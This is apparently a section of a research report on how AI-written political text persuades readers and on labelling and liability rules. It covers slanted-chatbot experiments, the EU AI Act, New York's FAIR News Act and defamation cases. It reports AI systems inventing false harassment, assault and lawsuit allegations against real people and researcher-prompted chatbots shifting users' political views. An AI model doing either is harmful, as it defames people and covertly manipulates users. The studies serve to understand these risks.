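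In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two obscure topics and gave their opinion of each on a seven-point scale before and after. One was an idea that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. The other was an idea that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing. On the conservative topics, Democrats moved right after using the conservative chatbot and left after using the liberal one, compared with Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans also moved left after using the liberal chatbot. On the liberal topics, members of both parties moved right after using the conservative chatbot.

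The researchers measured these effects with an ordinal logistic regression, in which raising *e* to a coefficient gives an odds ratio. For Democrats who discussed a conservative topic with the conservative chatbot, the coefficient was 0.98, so their odds of moving right by at least any given amount were about 2.7 (e^0.98) times those of Democrats who used the neutral chatbot. On liberal topics, the coefficients for the conservative chatbot were 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans, so the odds were about four times as high.

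The liberal chatbot had no more effect on liberal topics than the neutral one, probably because the neutral one had already moved supporters of both parties to the left. GPT-3.5 may have leaned left without being prompted to, or people may have become more supportive of multifamily housing once they knew what it was. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

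In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points, for participants whose chatbot opposed their politics.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
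|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the clearest effects were on education and veterans for Democrats, and on education and public safety for Republicans. The other four changes could be due to chance.

About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, but it seemed to influence them as much as those who didn't. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from noticing. People who said they knew more about AI than average also seemed harder to influence, but only in a few of the comparisons.

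The opinion task is fairly close to how people use a chatbot for news, since 81% of participants began by asking what the topic was. In the budget task, 48% asked for the chatbot's opinion. An analysis of the budget conversations found the three versions used similar persuasive techniques but framed the choices differently. The conservative chatbot stressed safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one stressed fairness and vulnerable residents.

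However, the instructions made these chatbots far more partisan than an ordinary one. On a standard political quiz, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one. Fisher and colleagues also measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

### Summaries, messages and news articles

AI text can also influence people who only read it rather than talk to a chatbot. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about one of four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle.

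The summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction (*d* = 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms). An effect of that size would put the average person who saw a summary at about the 60th percentile of those who saw none. Summaries that stressed harms also reduced support for related policies (*d* = 0.23), while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect (*d* = 0.04).

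Summaries that emphasized harms had a stronger effect on attitudes when they appeared at the top of the page, where search engines put them. Summaries that emphasized benefits had the most influence on people who knew little about the issue or trusted AI more. Opinions on health issues may be easier to change than opinions on abortion or immigration, so the effect on party politics could well be smaller.

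*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared the persuasive effects of AI-written messages and conversations with AI. British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after a model tried to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 percentage points further than a written message from the same model, which made it 41% more persuasive. These figures imply that the message moved them about 7 points and the conversation about 10. The results for GPT-4.5 were similar.

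A month after the GPT-4o conversations, between 36% and 42% of their persuasive effect remained. This is good evidence that a single conversation can have a lasting effect, but the model was arguing for a position. A news summary that leans slightly to one side would probably have a smaller effect.

The experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) did use news text, although it tested whether AI could reduce slant. Researchers collected headlines and subheadings from opinion articles by MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, and chose the ten that conservatives found most polarising. OpenAI's o3-mini then replaced emotional words with milder ones while keeping the facts and viewpoint. The paper found that AI editing could make partisan news more acceptable to the other side. Models simulating readers overestimated the benefit, so newsrooms should use real people to test how an edit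 affects their audience.

None of these experiments showed people an ordinary political article with the mild slant that a model adds without being asked to. Research on older media suggests that repeated exposure to slanted news can change how people vote. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. But those viewers could watch for hours a day, whereas many readers see AI text about politics only occasionally.

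### Whether an AI label helps

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labelling a policy message as written by AI or by a person had no significant effect on how far it moved readers' views, how accurate they thought it was or whether they intended to share it. Some participants saw an AI label, some saw a human label and some saw no label. The messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

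A review of earlier research, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes more mixed results. In one experiment, people found the same arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to AI rather than to a person, especially an expert. In another, people who learned that advice came from AI rated its source as less competent, but their view of the advice and their willingness to use it did not change.

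These findings are compatible, because people can think less of a source and still be influenced by what they read. A label could therefore reduce readers' trust in a newspaper without making a slanted story any less persuasive.

The evidence on accurate stories is weaker. In the labelling experiment, people did not judge AI-labelled messages to be less accurate, which is reassuring for a newspaper that publishes accurate AI-assisted stories. But those messages argued for policies, and readers may react differently to a news report they expected a journalist to write.

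A label that says only "AI-generated" also gives readers no way to tell a good story from a bad one. Suppose a newspaper labels 100 stories, 95 of which are accurate. If the label makes readers doubt all of them equally, 95 of those doubts are misplaced. Two more detailed labels for a summary of the Senate vote might read:

- "AI wrote this summary from our reporter's article. No editor has checked it."
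- "AI wrote this summary from our reporter's article. Our politics editor checked the facts and quotations."

The first gives readers a specific reason to open the full article, and the second tells them who is responsible if the vote count is wrong. Both are more useful than "AI-generated", but the experiments described here tested the effect of who readers thought had written a text and did not test statements about checking. A note that an editor checked the facts could also make readers trust a story too much if the check was hurried. The best label would lower belief in faulty stories more than in accurate ones, so a newsroom testing its labels needs to show readers both kinds.

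### The EU's disclosure rule

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued that July, politics is a matter of public interest, and text behind a paywall still counts as published. One example in the guidelines is a newspaper website's AI summary of a reporter's article about a town council decision.

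The newspaper can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a named person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval, a review by another AI system or simply having an editorial policy is not enough. The publisher should also make it easy to find contact details for whoever is responsible.

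If an editor approves an article about the immigration bill and software then rewrites it for another audience, the approval no longer counts, and the newspaper must review the new version or label it. The label must be visible at the start of the text, so a line in the website's terms of use would not satisfy the rule.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies, so a small publisher with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. Articles published before August 2 do not need new labels. A grace period until December 2 covered only the machine-readable marks that AI companies must add to the output of existing systems, not publishers' labels.

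The duty to label text on matters of public interest does not cover a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it, even though no editor sees it. The company must tell users that they are dealing with AI, but most already know that.

The rule also does not require the published text to be fair, or the label to explain what the AI did. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* includes practical advice on labels and an optional EU icon in three variants. The exception for carefully reviewed articles may be the most useful part of the law, because it gives publishers a reason to check AI text properly. Without that review, an article needs a label that some readers may dislike.

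### New York's FAIR News Act

The New York State Assembly's bill, the *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), would require a conspicuous notice at the top of news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created", or a spoken notice at the start of audio. Content eligible for copyright registration would be exempt. The state's attorney general could ask a court to stop violations, and the court could impose penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

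Both chambers passed the bill in June 2026. According to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul must sign or veto it by December 31. She had done neither as of October 1. The law would take effect 60 days after she signed it, which would be March 1, 2027, if she signed it on December 31.

In November, Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have made AI companies warn users about possible inaccuracies. Two lawmakers had introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and several colleagues. Hochul called the bill "inflexible" and thought it might violate free-speech protections because it covered artistic as well as factual content, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). The FAIR News Act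 is narrower, although its definition of news media includes entertainment programming. The veto suggests that Hochul takes free-speech objections seriously, but it does not show what she will do with the news bill.

Copyright depends on human authorship, so the exemption requires a different kind of work than the EU's does. The table shows how the two sets of rules would probably treat an article about the Senate vote.

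| How the newspaper produced the article | EU | New York, if the bill becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it and nobody reviewed it | Label | Label |
| AI wrote it, and an editor checked every fact but changed nothing | No label | Label |
| AI wrote it, and a reporter rewrote it extensively without checking the facts | Label | No label |

Readers would learn more about an article's reliability from the EU's approach, because accuracy depends more on careful checking than on who wrote the text.

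### Arguments over mandatory labels

Unions and publishers disagree about the New York bill. The Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) lists backing from other unions and from unionised newsrooms, including those at ABC News, The Atlantic and Fortune. The NewsGuild of New York (2026) argues that the bill would force media companies to be open about their use of AI. Jon Schleuss, president of the national NewsGuild, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines whenever they like and that nobody can enforce them.

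Schleuss's complaint is fair, but the final bill would do little about it. Legislators removed earlier provisions that required human oversight of AI and protected journalists' sources. A newsroom could comply with the bill by labelling an article that nobody had checked. Union contracts can require more, as Politico's did.

The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* objects that the bill punishes the use of a tool even when the story is accurate. It also objects that a local station could be liable for an international news agency's report without knowing that AI had helped to write it. The second objection is more convincing, because a station can decide how to label its own work but may have no way to find out how an agency produced a report. Such a law should at least let the station rely on what the agency tells it.

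Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, objects on constitutional grounds. He argues that the state would force a news organisation to adopt the government's message about a controversial technology. He also fears that officials could use court orders against newsrooms they dislike. A publisher could presumably satisfy an order by adding the label, but before that the attorney general, an elected official whom the newsroom covers, would have serious power to investigate how it wrote the story.

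Opponents disagree about how much the bill would change. The broadcasters expect its practical effect to be small because nearly everything they broadcast is eligible for copyright. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), from a think tank that favours limited government, predicts that the exemption would create work because editors would have to settle a question of copyright law for each story. Both could be right, since that question is easier to settle for a television report with a human presenter than for an AI-drafted article with a few edited paragraphs. Large publishers can pay lawyers to decide the harder cases, but R Street worries that small ones will label everything or stop using AI.

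The bill does not define "substantially" either. Hilke Schellman, a journalism professor at New York University, asks whether the term covers research or help with grammar. The EU's guidelines do give worked examples of what counts as review, although publishers still have to judge individual cases.

### Liability for false statements

A label does not necessarily protect a company from a defamation claim, a claim that a false statement damaged someone's reputation. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a Hamburg case in which Grok falsely stated on the social network X that an association received government funding. The court ruled that a chatbot's operator is liable for such statements if the public can see them.

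In June, a Munich court reached a similar conclusion about Google's AI Overviews. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own "independent, new, and substantive statements". The summaries made false claims that their cited sources did not support. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the answers. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the court found that a disclaimer asking users to check the answers was not enough. Google plans to appeal.

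American law is more favourable to AI companies, especially when the subject is a politician. Public officials and other public figures must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It is unclear how to apply that test when no one at the company wrote or read the statement.

In an early case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT and lost. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) considers the result reasonable on the facts. The only person who received the statement had seen several warnings about errors and concluded that it was false. Walters also could not show any recoverable damages. The warnings helped OpenAI, but the case would be different if a voter believed a chatbot's false story about a candidate and repeated it.

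A lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck may test this. He alleges that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, spread false sexual assault accusations against him and linked him to a white supremacist. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the case proceed and called it "a new frontier for defamation law", according to Claims Journal (2026). The ruling does not decide whether Google is liable.

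False statements about what officials have done can also harm others. In a Minnesota case described by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a company alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. It is seeking more than $100 million, and the case is now in state court.

A newspaper that publishes AI text under its own name is in a weaker legal position than a chatbot company, because it chose to print the words. To use the EU's exception from labelling, it must also identify who is legally responsible for them. But defamation law covers only false statements that harm someone's reputation, so a senator could sue over an invented claim that she took a bribe, but not over an accurate article about the immigration bill that quoted only her opponents.
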